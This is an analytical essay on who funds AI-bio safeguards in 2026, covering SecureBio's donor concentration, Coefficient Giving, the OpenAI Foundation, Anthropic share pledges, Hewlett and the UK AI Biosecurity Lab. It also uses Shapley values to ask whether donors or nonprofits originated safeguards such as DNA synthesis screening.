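According to Jeff Kaufman, nearly everyone willing to fund SecureBio's early-warning work had some tie to an AI company. Yet several new sources of money appeared in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation made large grants, Anthropic's staff became rich on paper, the Hewlett Foundation paid for a study of AI and biology, and the British government promised £100 million for a new laboratory. But by early December very little of this money had gone to AI-bio safeguards, and Coefficient Giving, already the main donor, had grown too.

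### How much donors gave before 2026

In early 2024 a researcher on contract to Open Philanthropy estimated that foundations spent about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, of which roughly 4 per cent came from donors in the effective altruism movement. Replying to a reader, the researcher said, without much confidence, that these donors probably gave over 80 per cent of the philanthropic money for work specifically on global catastrophic biological risks.

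These are the best figures available, partly because few people have tried to produce any. A literature review for a later paper found only three independent pieces on biosecurity grantmakers in seven years.

The researcher searched the web for funders with terms such as "bioterrorism" and "influenza", then added donors that nonprofits named in their own reports. For each of more than 100 foundations, the researcher guessed a low and a high figure for yearly biosecurity spending and usually took the midpoint. The midpoints totaled about $1.2 billion. Some of the ranges were very wide. The one for CEPI, the vaccine funder, was $27 million to $327 million, because some of its money comes from the Gates Foundation and could be counted twice.

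As a check, the researcher assumed that 1 per cent of all philanthropic spending on public health, estimated at about $130 billion, went to biosecurity, which gave $1.3 billion. The researcher then averaged this with the low total from the list of foundations, $780 million, to get the final figure of about $1 billion.

The researcher spent about 40 hours on this, including 34 on the list and only three on dividing the money by subject, and was about 70 per cent confident that the true total was between $500 million and $2 billion.

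A reader soon noticed that the spreadsheet counted a foundation's full weight under every subject it supported, so foundations with many interests counted too much. Correcting this cut the estimate for catastrophic risks from $42.3 million to $37.6 million and raised the one for rapid vaccines from $261 million to $309 million. Another reader pointed out that the researcher had mistaken a five-year, $88.2 billion White House budget request for a single year's spending. The United States actually spent about $24.3 billion in 2023.

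Neither mistake affected the list of foundations. But the 1 per cent assumption rested partly on the second, the wrong American figure, so the agreement between the two methods is a weaker check than it first seemed.

The figure of 80 per cent is even less certain. To measure spending on catastrophic risks, the researcher added up only the larger effective altruist donors: Open Philanthropy at $30 million a year, a Dutch-based group called Effective Giving at $10 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $1.7 million and Founders Pledge at $1 million. Together they gave about 4 per cent of $1 billion. To allow for other donors, the researcher guessed that all philanthropic spending on such risks was at most 5 per cent of the total, and 4 is 80 per cent of 5.

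The conclusion is probably still broadly right. The researcher did look for work on catastrophic risks outside the movement, and the main policy groups the search found, including NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre, were Open Philanthropy grantees.

### Choosing what to divide by

Open Philanthropy's estimated $30 million a year can look trivial or dominant, depending on the total it is compared with.

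| Compared with | Estimated yearly total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| All biosecurity spending, including governments | about $130 billion | 0.02% |
| All biosecurity philanthropy | about $1 billion | 3% |
| Philanthropy for catastrophic biological risks | at most $50 million | at least 60% |
| Biosecurity giving by the larger effective altruist donors | $42.7 million | 70% |

Open Philanthropy was either a minor biosecurity donor or the source of most of the field's funding, depending on which funders are counted. The second row includes Wellcome, the Gates Foundation, CEPI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which together gave nearly $1 billion by the researcher's midpoint estimates, mostly for vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on pathogens. One reader argued that this work should count because faster vaccine development would also help against an engineered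 virus.

That is a good reason to use the wider total when asking how well the world is preparing for pandemics, but the total is a poor guide to where a group like SecureBio could seek funding. An evaluator that Open Philanthropy turned down in 2024 could not have expected a vaccine fund to pay for tests of chatbots. The researcher struggled to find any work explicitly about AI and biology that was not funded by effective altruists. The one exception among the larger donors listed was the Musk Foundation, at about $1.3 million a year.

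The researcher also estimated NTI's spending on its biological programme at about $4.8 million a year. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's 2023 award, which averages $2.6 million a year, covered a little over half of it.

### SecureBio's donors in 2023 and 2024

The same problem arises with a single organisation. Grantable lists grants to SecureBio worth $4,575,018 from eight grantmakers in 2023 and 2024.

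| Grantmaker | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $1,927,937 | 42.1% | 0.178 |
| Aphorism Foundation | $1,160,000 | 25.4% | 0.064 |
| Founders Pledge | $890,159 | 19.5% | 0.038 |
| Waking Up Foundation | $270,000 | 5.9% | 0.003 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $190,000 | 4.2% | 0.002 |
| Three others | $136,922 | 3.0% | under 0.001 |

Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the results. The sum is 1 for a single donor and 0.1 for ten equal donors. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. For SecureBio the sum is about 0.285, equivalent to 3.5 equal donors. That would be a fairly good spread of funding for a group founded in 2022.

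However, SecureBio's own tax filings show that the list is badly incomplete. Cause IQ gives its contributions for 2023 as $4,245,450, and Siviq gives $6,816,844 for 2024. The listed grants cover about 82 per cent of the first figure but only 16 per cent of the second, or 41 per cent of the two years together. (These percentages are approximate because Good Ventures' accounting year runs from July to June and SecureBio's follows the calendar.)

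The largest missing item is almost certainly Open Philanthropy's $4 million award of November 2024. SecureBio's balance sheet supports this, showing that promised grants it had not yet received rose from $382,747 at the end of 2023 to $2,580,337 at the end of 2024. If SecureBio had recorded the whole $4 million and received one of three equal instalments, Open Philanthropy would still have owed it $2,666,667, or slightly less after the usual accounting discount for money that arrives later. That is close to the 2024 year-end figure, though that figure could include other promised grants.

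Adding the $4 million to Grantable's list raises Good Ventures' share from 42 to 69 per cent and cuts the equivalent number of donors from 3.5 to two. That leaves about $2.5 million in contributions with no named donor. If all of it came from donors not on the list, Good Ventures' share falls to about 54 per cent and the equivalent number of donors is between 2.8 and 3.3. So SecureBio probably depended on one donor for about half of its contributions, which could not be learned from the compiled list alone.

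Regranters distort the measure in both directions. Founders Pledge counts as one donor in the table, but it passes on gifts from many members. If ten of them had contributed equally to its $890,159, the original 3.5 would rise to four. Vanguard Charitable holds accounts for thousands of unrelated people, any of whom might also have given to SecureBio by another route and so been counted twice. Kindora lists a further $66,000 through Fidelity's charitable fund, a similar body, but Grantable does not include that money.

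Payments for services are missing too. SecureBio's contract income rose from $18,529 in 2023 to $326,249 in 2024, when it was about 4 per cent of revenue. Its audited accounts for 2024 also include $1,044,371 of expenses that its tax return leaves out. Such gaps usually come from donated services. If this one does, somebody gave SecureBio free work worth about a seventh of its revenue, and no list of funders includes them.

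A new donor can also make an organisation's funding more concentrated. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio in 2026 was more than twice SecureBio's total revenue in 2024. For a year or so, the foundation may well provide more of SecureBio's money than all its other sources combined.

### Coefficient Giving's larger budget

In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving held an open call for biosecurity funding proposals, which closed on 11 May. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2026), its biosecurity team expected to direct over $100 million that year, more than three times the researcher's estimate for Open Philanthropy two years earlier.

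Applicants had to describe their idea in no more than 500 words. Coefficient Giving wanted ways to stop infections spreading, technical safeguards, policy work, and programmes to bring people into the field. Its suggested projects ranged from air filters made from household textiles to stockpiles of protective equipment for a whole country's key workers.

Coefficient Giving's two priorities for AI and biology were evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger" and work to build safeguards against misuse and then try to break them. It suggested testing whether AI models can help experts, as opposed to beginners, with new and dangerous pathogens. It also suggested a permanent organisation that would regularly check whether a well-funded group could get past AI companies' safeguards. Other suggested projects would use AI to find and fix weaknesses in synthesis screening,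 or measure how quickly models with public weights were catching up on dangerous abilities. Coefficient Giving also invited campaigns for enforceable screening laws in the United States and the European Union.

These suggestions are relevant to the complaint that a dominant donor sets the field's agenda. An open call allows people the donor's staff have never met to apply, and Coefficient Giving invited ideas outside its categories. But groups that need money are still likely to propose the projects that the largest donor has just said it favours.

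Coefficient Giving also listed lower priorities, saying it was "much less likely" to fund several kinds of work, including the detection of new pathogens by sequencing everything in a sample. SecureBio's Detection division does this work, and Coefficient Giving had given it $3,430,000 15 months earlier, under its former name, Open Philanthropy. In August the OpenAI Foundation gave the division five times as much. This is the best example from 2026 of how a wider funder base can help, because a second donor paid for work that the first had made a lower priority.

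A rough calculation suggests little change across the field as a whole. In the 2024 estimate, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $30 million a year and the other large effective altruist donors gave $12.7 million, so Open Philanthropy's share was 70 per cent. If those other donors still give the same amount, adding the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million and a $3.4 million award from Hewlett would more than double the total from other donors, to $33.3 million. Coefficient Giving's share would still rise to 75 per cent, because its own figure is now $100 million. Including the $10.6 million that Sentinel Bio raised in 2024 would bring that share back to about 70 per cent. The calculation leaves out unannounced gifts and counts some multi-year awards as if they were for one year, so it cannot settle whether the funder base widened.

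Some of Coefficient Giving's $100 million may come from the outside donors who supplied over $200 million for all its causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the organisation could serve more donors because she and Moskovitz were close to giving at a rate that would eventually use up their fortune. But the two shared funds she mentioned were for lead poisoning and economic growth, and it is unclear how much of the outside money reaches biosecurity.

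Even if much of it does, these donors widen only part of the funder base. A grantee is safer with ten donors than with one because it can survive losing one of them. But if all ten follow the same staff's advice, an applicant whom the staff reject gains nothing from the additional donors.

### The OpenAI Foundation's other giving

The OpenAI Foundation has its own staff and makes its own decisions, so in that respect it gives applicants a second place to apply. Most of its known spending on biology is unrelated to weapons. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. The grants will support data on how the body absorbs drugs, records of failed drug programmes, and measurements to help design personal cancer vaccines. This was the foundation's second science programme, after one on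 Alzheimer's disease that began in April.

Mahajan and Trefethen do not give a total for biosecurity. The $17.2 million for SecureBio went to its Detection division, so it did not fund AI-bio safeguards.

The two funders' aims may conflict. The OpenAI Foundation is paying for more public biological data because it expects AI to turn the data into treatments. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals invited research into whether a lack of particular biological datasets is holding back dangerous AI models. The examples the foundation has described seem harmless in this respect. Still, having funders with different hopes and fears is useful, since each has reason to notice what the other might miss.

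They may not differ much, though. Jacob Trefethen, who co-wrote the announcement, came to the foundation from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, his former chief executive, mentioned the move in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said that the two organisations had chosen some of the same issues and that Coefficient Giving tried to "share notes". This may help them avoid funding the same thing twice, but an idea that fails to impress one of them may also have a harder time at the other.

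### Money from Anthropic's shares

Berger also said that far larger sums, around $40 billion a year or "four or five Gates Foundations", could follow if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. He based this on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10 per cent of that a year, the total would be $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. The figure covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare.

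Even a small share of this money would transform biosecurity funding. Coefficient Giving was on course to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and its $100 million for biosecurity was about 5 per cent of that. The same share of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, twice the 2024 estimate for all biosecurity philanthropy. Even half of one per cent would be $200 million. But nobody knows what share the new donors will choose, and Berger said that he had "basically no idea" what to expect from them because they were individuals.

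Anthropic went public on 19 November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three separate routes by which its shares could reach charities.

The largest firm commitment is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic gave the fund 846.8 million of its own shares, a 5 per cent stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic had not announced when the fund would begin making grants.

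Anthropic's employees are another source. About half have joined a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, giving three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion.

Anthropic's seven founders have also said they will give away 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. But the company describes these pledges in its listing filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided the amounts, the timing or the recipients.

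Almost none of this money could have reached biosecurity groups in 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. The founders may have to wait up to a year. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on. Transluce's accounts for 2025 show that some Anthropic staff gave before the listing. Anthropic's own recent commitments, according to Canelakes, were for San Francisco charities, research on jobs, a fellowship scheme and a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and none was for biosecurity.

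The value of the promises also changes daily with the share price. It moved by tens of billions of dollars in two weeks, so nonprofits cannot rely on it to hire scientists. TechCrunch put the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Four days later the price was $87.64, and they were worth $144 billion. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the shares stood about 45 per cent above their offer price of $83, which would make the total nearly $200 billion.

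Anthropic's matching scheme raises a problem for evaluators in particular. When a long-serving employee gives $25,000 in shares to a group that tests AI models, the company adds $75,000. The employee chooses the charity, but three quarters of the money comes from Anthropic. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had presented its charitable giving to prospective investors as an expense, which confirms that the shareholders are paying. An evaluator that refuses grants from AI companies but accepts gifts from their staff would have to decide whether a matched gift counts as a company grant or a staff gift. Apollo Research's rule against company grants, for example, would be easy to get around if it did not cover matched gifts.

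### The Hewlett award

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, whose money comes from a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, is the new donor with the least connection to the others. On 12 September it awarded $3.4 million for the University of Virginia's study of benchmark scores and practical ability.

The UVA School of Data Science describes a study design that addresses several criticisms of the 2023 studies. The team plans to recruit about 150 students in biology and related subjects and randomly assign each to use either an advanced AI model or an ordinary web search. The students will write or correct laboratory instructions. Signature Science, a contractor, will then try to follow the instructions in a real laboratory without knowing which group they came from. All the experiments use harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

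The web-search group and the laboratory work fill the main gaps in the earlier studies, though not completely. Because students will write the instructions and professionals will follow them, the study cannot test whether a beginner with a chatbot would have the manual skill to do the work. The team will also test whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging the rest of it.

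Because Hewlett is paying for this study, critics cannot easily attribute the result to an AI company's money if it finds that chatbots give little practical help, or to Open Philanthropy's if it finds that they help a great deal. But the single award of $3.4 million is about a thirtieth of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget for the year, and other groups could plan around Hewlett's funding only if it continued.

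### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government's contribution was much larger. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, promised £100 million of public money for an independent nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable models. Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will help with research and tools.

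The headline figure of £300 million therefore combines the government's £100 million, which the laboratory can spend on staff, buildings or experiments, with the companies' credits, which it can spend only on those companies' products. As with other in-kind support, the stated value of the credits is probably higher than what they cost the companies to provide. The credits could still be very useful, because designing vaccines with AI takes a great deal of computing that the laboratory would otherwise have to buy.

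The laboratory will first use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. These are defences against disease in general. The Cabinet Office mentions that AI could make harmful work easier, and the laboratory's mission includes preventing biological threats. But the laboratory's first projects do not include testing models for dangerous knowledge or screening DNA orders. It may take these up later.

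The laboratory will also be a new organisation, not a new source of grants. The government has not said that it will fund groups such as SecureBio or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, so they could end 2026 with the same donors as before. The laboratory might commission work from them. It might equally become a well-funded competitor for staff and donations, because the government wants philanthropists to contribute to it as well.

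### How independent the new sources are

| Source | Announced in 2026 | Known to be for AI-bio safeguards | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $100 million for biosecurity | An unknown part | Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, and possible new donors there |
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2 million for SecureBio, over $125 million for health data | None | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
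| Anthropic's fund, staff and founders | Shares worth well over $100 billion | None yet | Own shares in Anthropic |
| Hewlett Foundation | $3.4 million | All of it | None known |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million of public money, up to £200 million in kind | None in its first projects | OpenAI and Anthropic supply up to two thirds |

Hewlett's award is the only new money in the table that clearly went towards AI-bio safeguards. It is also the only money from a source with no known tie to an AI company, apart from the British government's own £100 million.

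The position of Moskovitz and Tuna is less clear. Their Facebook fortune and most of their giving long predate the boom in AI shares. In June 2023 Good Ventures reported $5.9 billion in assets, including $2.4 billion in company shares. In 2025 Moskovitz gave his charity an Anthropic stake reportedly worth about $500 million, though it may no longer hold all of it. Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between February 2026 and its listing in November, so if the charity kept the shares, they could now be worth several billion dollars. Because he gave the stake away, Moskovitz no longer gains personally from the company's success, but his charity would have more to give.

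The usual measure of funder concentration, the sum of squared funding shares, does not capture donors' shared dependence on AI companies. If a nonprofit has four equal donors, the sum is 0.25, equivalent to four donors, even if three of them hold their wealth in AI stocks. If the price of those stocks collapsed, all three would have less to give. Counting them as one donor raises the sum to 0.625, equivalent to 1.6 donors. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy could offer help to some of FTX's grantees. In a crash of AI stocks, the donors best placed to rescue each other's grantees might be in financial trouble at the same time.

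Critics worry about donors' opinions as well as prices. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, raises the possibility that donors from Anthropic will hold similar views and will probably favour the company. Even if these donors made no demands, groups that produce tests Anthropic finds useful would attract more gifts from its employees than groups that want the government to restrict the company, and after some years would be much bigger.

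The reply is that Anthropic's thousands of employees are separate donors. Some disagree with the company, and people in other industries give to charities that criticise those industries. Many joined Anthropic because they were worried about dangerous AI, so they may be more willing than most rich people to pay for safeguards. Berger rejected the idea that Coefficient Giving was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation" and told Smith that it did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between AI companies. However, Smith also reported that Coefficient Giving was a favourite of Anthropic's executives and would probably be one of the two main channels for the new money. If the employees give through it, one team will again choose the grantees.

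Early in 2026, one critic proposed a way to test the fear for AI safety groups in general. If it is justified, the critic expects that within five years wealth from Anthropic will supply over 40 per cent of those groups' funding, and that groups calling for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The critic will accept having been wrong if over half the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. The same test would suit biosecurity, but it cannot begin until Anthropic employees can give away their shares in spring 2027.

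## Did the funders or the nonprofits originate the safeguards?

Several parties have a claim to originating most of the AI-bio safeguards now in use. The originator of a safeguard is the party whose initiative it depended on. Different parties can show different kinds of initiative, so it helps to break the question into four tests.

### Four tests

The first test is who had the idea. Published proposals and meeting records can date an idea, but they favour people who write things down, and the prospect of funding affects what people write. In *Funder-initiated startups*, an early blog post, Open Philanthropy's staff speculated that people with an idea for a nonprofit may not draft a proposal until they have found a very interested funder.

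The second test is who started the organisation that did the work. Open Philanthropy's staff had expected that full-time founders nearly always started nonprofits, and were surprised by how many major ones a funder had taken the lead in creating. They suggested this may be because a new company can prove its worth by selling something, while a new nonprofit's survival often depends on one donor's preferences. They still considered creating an organisation "something of a last resort" for a funder, because it takes much more work than supporting an existing one.

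The third question is who chose the task. The type of grant is only a rough guide to this, because a nonprofit with one large donor may choose tasks it expects the donor to like, and a restricted grant may pay for a project that the nonprofit proposed.

The last test is what would have happened without the money. Nobody can observe that, so the best evidence is whether other donors were willing to pay, whether the work had begun before the grant, and what happened to similar work when a donor withdrew.

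A donor can pay for a safeguard without passing any of these tests, for example by funding an existing organisation to develop an old idea that the organisation chose, when someone else would have paid for it. At the other extreme, a donor can think of a project, recruit people to run it and be the only one willing to fund it.

### How to divide shared credit

The last test suggests a measure called counterfactual impact, which is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without a particular person or organization. Suppose a safeguard is worth 100 and needs both a donor and a nonprofit. Each can claim all 100, because there would be no safeguard without it. The claims add up to 200, twice the value of the safeguard.

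Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a measure from game theory that avoids this. A party's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins the project, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. With one donor and one nonprofit, there are two possible orders. Whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 100, so each gets an average of 50.

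Suppose a second donor would also have paid. The three parties can join in six orders. The nonprofit adds 100 in the four orders where at least one donor has already joined, so its average is 67. Each donor adds 100 only in the one order where the nonprofit comes first and that donor comes second, so its average is 17. With one donor and two equally capable nonprofits, the donor gets 67 and each nonprofit gets 17.

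| Parties available | Counterfactual claims | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One donor, one nonprofit | Donor 100, nonprofit 100 | Donor 50, nonprofit 50 |
| Two donors, one nonprofit | Each donor 0, nonprofit 100 | Each donor 17, nonprofit 67 |
| One donor, two nonprofits | Donor 100, each nonprofit 0 | Donor 67, each nonprofit 17 |
| One full donor, one donor who could pay for half the result, one nonprofit | Full donor 50, half donor 0, nonprofit 100 | Full donor 33, half donor 8, nonprofit 58 |

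Credit therefore depends on who could be replaced. If one side has a single member and the other has *n* interchangeable members, the single member adds nothing only when it joins first, which happens in one order out of *n* + 1. Its share is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1). (Sempere suggests (*n* − 1)/*n* without proving it, but that formula does not fit most of the examples in the same essay.)

Sempere also applied the measure to Open Philanthropy, using invented numbers. The model has 500 possible projects, each worth 1 per cent less than the one before. Open Philanthropy can pay for 250 of them, and ten smaller foundations can pay for 20 each. Open Philanthropy has more than half the money but gets only about 8 per cent of the credit, because the smaller foundations could have funded the best projects without it. If Open Philanthropy can pay for 450 projects and there are no other donors, it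 gets 50 per cent of the credit.

Work on catastrophic biological risks was closer to the second situation for most of 2015 to 2022. Other foundations had more money for health but showed little interest in these projects. The last row of the table probably describes the field better than either of Sempere's extremes, since many grantees could have raised a smaller amount elsewhere.

### Why the measure is a poor historian

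The Shapley value ignores the order in which people actually joined. Sempere considers this an advantage, because it stops donors from waiting until others have paid and then claiming credit for the whole result. But that order matters a great deal to someone who wants to know who started a field.

The measure can also credit donors who gave nothing. With two donors, only one needs to pay, but the other still gets 17 because it would have paid. A nonprofit's share therefore changes when donors come and go. In the autumn of 2022, SecureBio had two large backers, the FTX Future Fund and, by November, Open Philanthropy. If each would have paid for all of its work, SecureBio's share was 67. It fell to 50 when FTX collapsed, although SecureBio's staff were doing the same work.

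Results also depend on how we group the parties. Good Ventures supplied the money and Open Philanthropy chose the grants. If we count them as one donor, that donor and the nonprofit each get half the credit. If we count them as two separate and essential parties, each of the three gets a third, so the donors together get two thirds. Sempere found the same problem in an example about vaccination in India, where dividing the government into ten agencies changed the credit due to a small charity.

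There is also a philosophical objection, which Derek Parfit made to a cruder method that splits credit for a group's achievement equally. Suppose one donor has already paid half the cost of a project worth 15. A second donor can complete it or fund something else worth 10. Half of 15 is only 7.5, so a donor who wanted the larger share would choose the other project and leave the world worse off. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the first payment can no longer change, so the second donor should get credit for all 15. That seems right, but it means a donor's share of the credit for past work is a poor guide to whether it should give again.

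The measure also requires a value for every combination of parties that never worked together, and nobody has those figures for biosecurity. The numbers can therefore show why replaceability matters, but they can't establish how a particular safeguard came about.

### Applying the tests

The table gives the best available answer to each test, with the strength of the evidence in brackets. "Strong" means dated records support the answer, or a witness who had reason to deny it accepts it. "Fair" means the dates fit but the main witnesses have something to gain. "Weak" means the answer is an inference, and "blank" means there is no useful public evidence.

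| Safeguard | Who had the idea | Who started the organisation | Who chose the task | Without the money | Likely originating actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic synthesis screening | Scientists and DNA companies (fair) | Five DNA companies, for the main consortium (strong) | Sloan chose the subject of its study, companies wrote the protocol (fair) | Probably later or less thorough (weak) | Researchers and companies jointly, with help from Sloan and Carnegie (fair) |
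| IBBIS | NTI (strong) | NTI (strong) | NTI (fair) | Delay, or a different donor (weak) | NTI (strong) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio (fair) | Kevin Esvelt and colleagues (fair) | Probably SecureBio (weak) | Blank | SecureBio (fair) |
| RAND's policy work | Officials, RAND staff and others (weak) | RAND existed decades earlier (strong) | RAND's leaders and the White House (fair) | Blank | The White House for the order, RAND staff for parts of it (fair) |
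| British screening guidance | Earlier researchers and American officials (fair) | British government (strong) | British government (fair) | Probably similar guidance, perhaps later (weak) | British government (fair) |

Open Philanthropy is not the likely originator of any safeguard in the table. But it contributed more than the last column suggests, particularly to the newer screening tools and to the organisations that made three of the other safeguards possible.

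Open Philanthropy could not have originated basic synthesis screening, which companies and the American government had adopted by 2010. Of the donors involved, Sloan has the best claim to having done so, because it studied the field and invited proposals instead of waiting for applications. But it shared the work with Carnegie, so neither foundation was obviously irreplaceable.

Suppose screening needed at least one of the two foundations, at least one of the two groups of researchers they funded, and the consent of the large DNA companies acting together. The Shapley values, out of 100, would then be about 53 for the companies together and 12 for each foundation and each group of researchers. The exact numbers mean little, but the example shows why companies may deserve more credit than histories written by nonprofits tend to give them.

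Open Philanthropy has a better claim to having originated the free screening tool that came later. In October 2018, NTI convened scientists, companies and international bodies in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a project that Open Philanthropy funded. The participants agreed to take several proposals forward, and the first on NTI's list was "a universal platform to prevent illicit gene synthesis". Working groups were planned for 2019, around when NTI began developing its screening tool.

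This is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy funded a safeguard from the start. It does well on the last test because it had doubted that anyone else would give NTI's biological programme much general support, so the project might not have happened without it. It does poorly on the first test because the idea came out of a meeting of experts, and the Sloan report had suggested approved screening software eleven years earlier.

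Another proposal from the same meeting was a set of standards to help funders and grantees identify biological risks. The Bio Funders Compact, which NTI launched in 2024, seems to have developed from this proposal.

NTI has a much clearer claim to have originated IBBIS. At the launch, NTI (2024) announced that it had identified the need for such an organisation and raised the money for the initial operating costs. A founder naturally takes credit at a launch, so the announcement is not enough on its own. But Yang, writing for Founders Pledge, agrees that NTI brought the idea to Founders Pledge in 2023. Because Founders Pledge had a reason to claim more of the credit, Yang's account is the best single piece of testimony about any of the five safeguards.

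The order of events also indicates that the idea of a separate organisation came from NTI rather than from a donor's commission. When NTI publicised its experts' proposal for IBBIS, it had already assembled an international steering group, and the experts were still asking governments, universities and philanthropists for support.

Open Philanthropy has an indirect claim to the idea for IBBIS, because it paid for the 2018 meeting that began the project from which IBBIS grew. Founders Pledge paid to launch the organisation. If Jaime Yassif first thought of such an organisation while she was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, before she moved to NTI, Open Philanthropy would deserve more credit for the idea, but there is no public record of when she thought of it.

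SecureBio has the best claim to having originated the Virology Capabilities Test. In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, the AI division says it designed the test and ran it on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety was a partner, so it is uncertain which group contributed which ideas.

AI companies also helped pay for the test, which SecureBio and others now use to judge those companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists the test among the projects that the Forum, an association of AI companies, supported through the AI Safety Fund. Open Philanthropy's broader grants therefore probably did not cover the whole cost.

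Neither funder published a document asking for this test. The AI Safety Fund also paid a second group, Nemesys Insights, to develop about 1,000 prompts on dangerous bacteria. That suggests the fund's managers wanted biological tests and found two groups able to write them, but both groups may have applied with their own ideas. Open Philanthropy's one grant specifically for the test came too late to have influenced its design.

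RAND is the hardest case to settle because its staff and government officials both worked on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and it is not clear which side approached the other. No public record connects the drafting to Open Philanthropy's biosecurity gift or to any other gift.

Philanthropic money may still have helped RAND work faster. A research organisation that depends on government contracts usually cannot begin a study until an agency orders it. Flexible gifts let its staff start on questions that no agency has asked, so they can be ready when officials need answers quickly. This is a plausible account of RAND in 2023, but confirming it would require RAND's internal budgets.

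British officials had an American model for their guidance. If the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had not held its workshop for them, another nonprofit or a university group could probably have run a similar one. The centre's smaller donors have a better claim to credit for the guidance than Open Philanthropy, whose grant came later, but they could show at most that their money made the guidance appear sooner or cover more.

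### The case for the donors

A supporter of Open Philanthropy could say that these tests are too narrow because they cover only individual safeguards, when the donor's achievement was the field that produced them. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy in its early years, made a general version of this argument in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1* (2015). He argued that funders have much of their impact through the problems they choose. Grantees cannot easily help with that choice because most of them exist to work on one problem.

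Open Philanthropy made that decision in about 2015, when few others would pay for work on catastrophic pandemics, and followed it with repeated grants to the same organisations and money for training. According to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, the $40 million in grants that Yassif recommended and managed at Open Philanthropy "rebuilt the field". NTI had reasons to be generous, since it was praising its own new vice president and the largest donor to its biological work. But "rebuilt" seems fair, because it implies that other people had built the field before 2010.

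A donor can also prompt new ideas by asking for them. Karnofsky noticed that some nonprofits had no idea what they would do with a much larger budget until a funder kept raising the question. His example was Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell had not thought of creating until Good Ventures took a strong interest in GiveWell's work. Part of NTI's 2017 grant was likewise for projects that NTI had not yet thought of. The public notices don't show what NTI spent that part on, but the 2018 project was the kind of work it could have funded.

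Open Philanthropy also sometimes took part in the planning. Before the 2017 grant, Yassif met several times with NTI's leaders, and according to Open Philanthropy she "reviewed and commented on NTI's proposed budget and project concept notes". Her comments are not public, so they could have been anything from corrections to new proposals.

Karnofsky's *Challenges of passive funding* distinguishes a passive funder, which chooses among other people's plans, from an active one, which helps to develop a strategy and finds partners to carry it out. By 2026 Coefficient Giving was acting more like an active funder. It published a list of projects it might fund and told applicants that it might help them refine or adjust their proposals. One of its suggestions was a programme to match co-founders for new biosecurity projects, through which Coefficient Giving would regularly help to start organisations.

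Other funders have also become more active. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio were funding a large laboratory study in which one group of beginners would attempt a procedure with an advanced AI model and another with only the internet. Whoever designed the experiment, the funders were paying for the laboratory work that the 2023 studies lacked.

### The case against the donors

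The dates are the main problem with crediting the donors for originating the safeguards. Screening was standard practice at the largest DNA companies six years before Open Philanthropy made biosecurity a priority. Esvelt held his views about engineered pandemics before Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio. All five safeguards existed before the 2026 call for projects.

Most of the demand for these measures came from DNA companies, AI companies and governments rather than donors, and they all had their own reasons to want them. The European Commission, for example, hired SecureBio and its partners because it had a new law to enforce. Even an excellent test, written by a nonprofit and paid for by a donor, protects no one unless companies or officials use it.

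Open Philanthropy did not claim to have originated many of the safeguards. In its review of 2023, a year when critics accused it of directing AI policy, it wrote that its funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in important developments across all its causes. Alexander Berger was even more restrained about biosecurity in an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He used housing reform and AI safety as examples of how early funding can build a field, and biosecurity as a caution. He wrote that the work before Covid had led to "some meaningful accomplishments", but that the world's response to the pandemic was poor and most of the necessary reforms had still not happened.

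These admissions deserve some weight because donors usually have reason to exaggerate their role. But a foundation that critics accuse of secretly running government policy also has an interest in describing its part as small.

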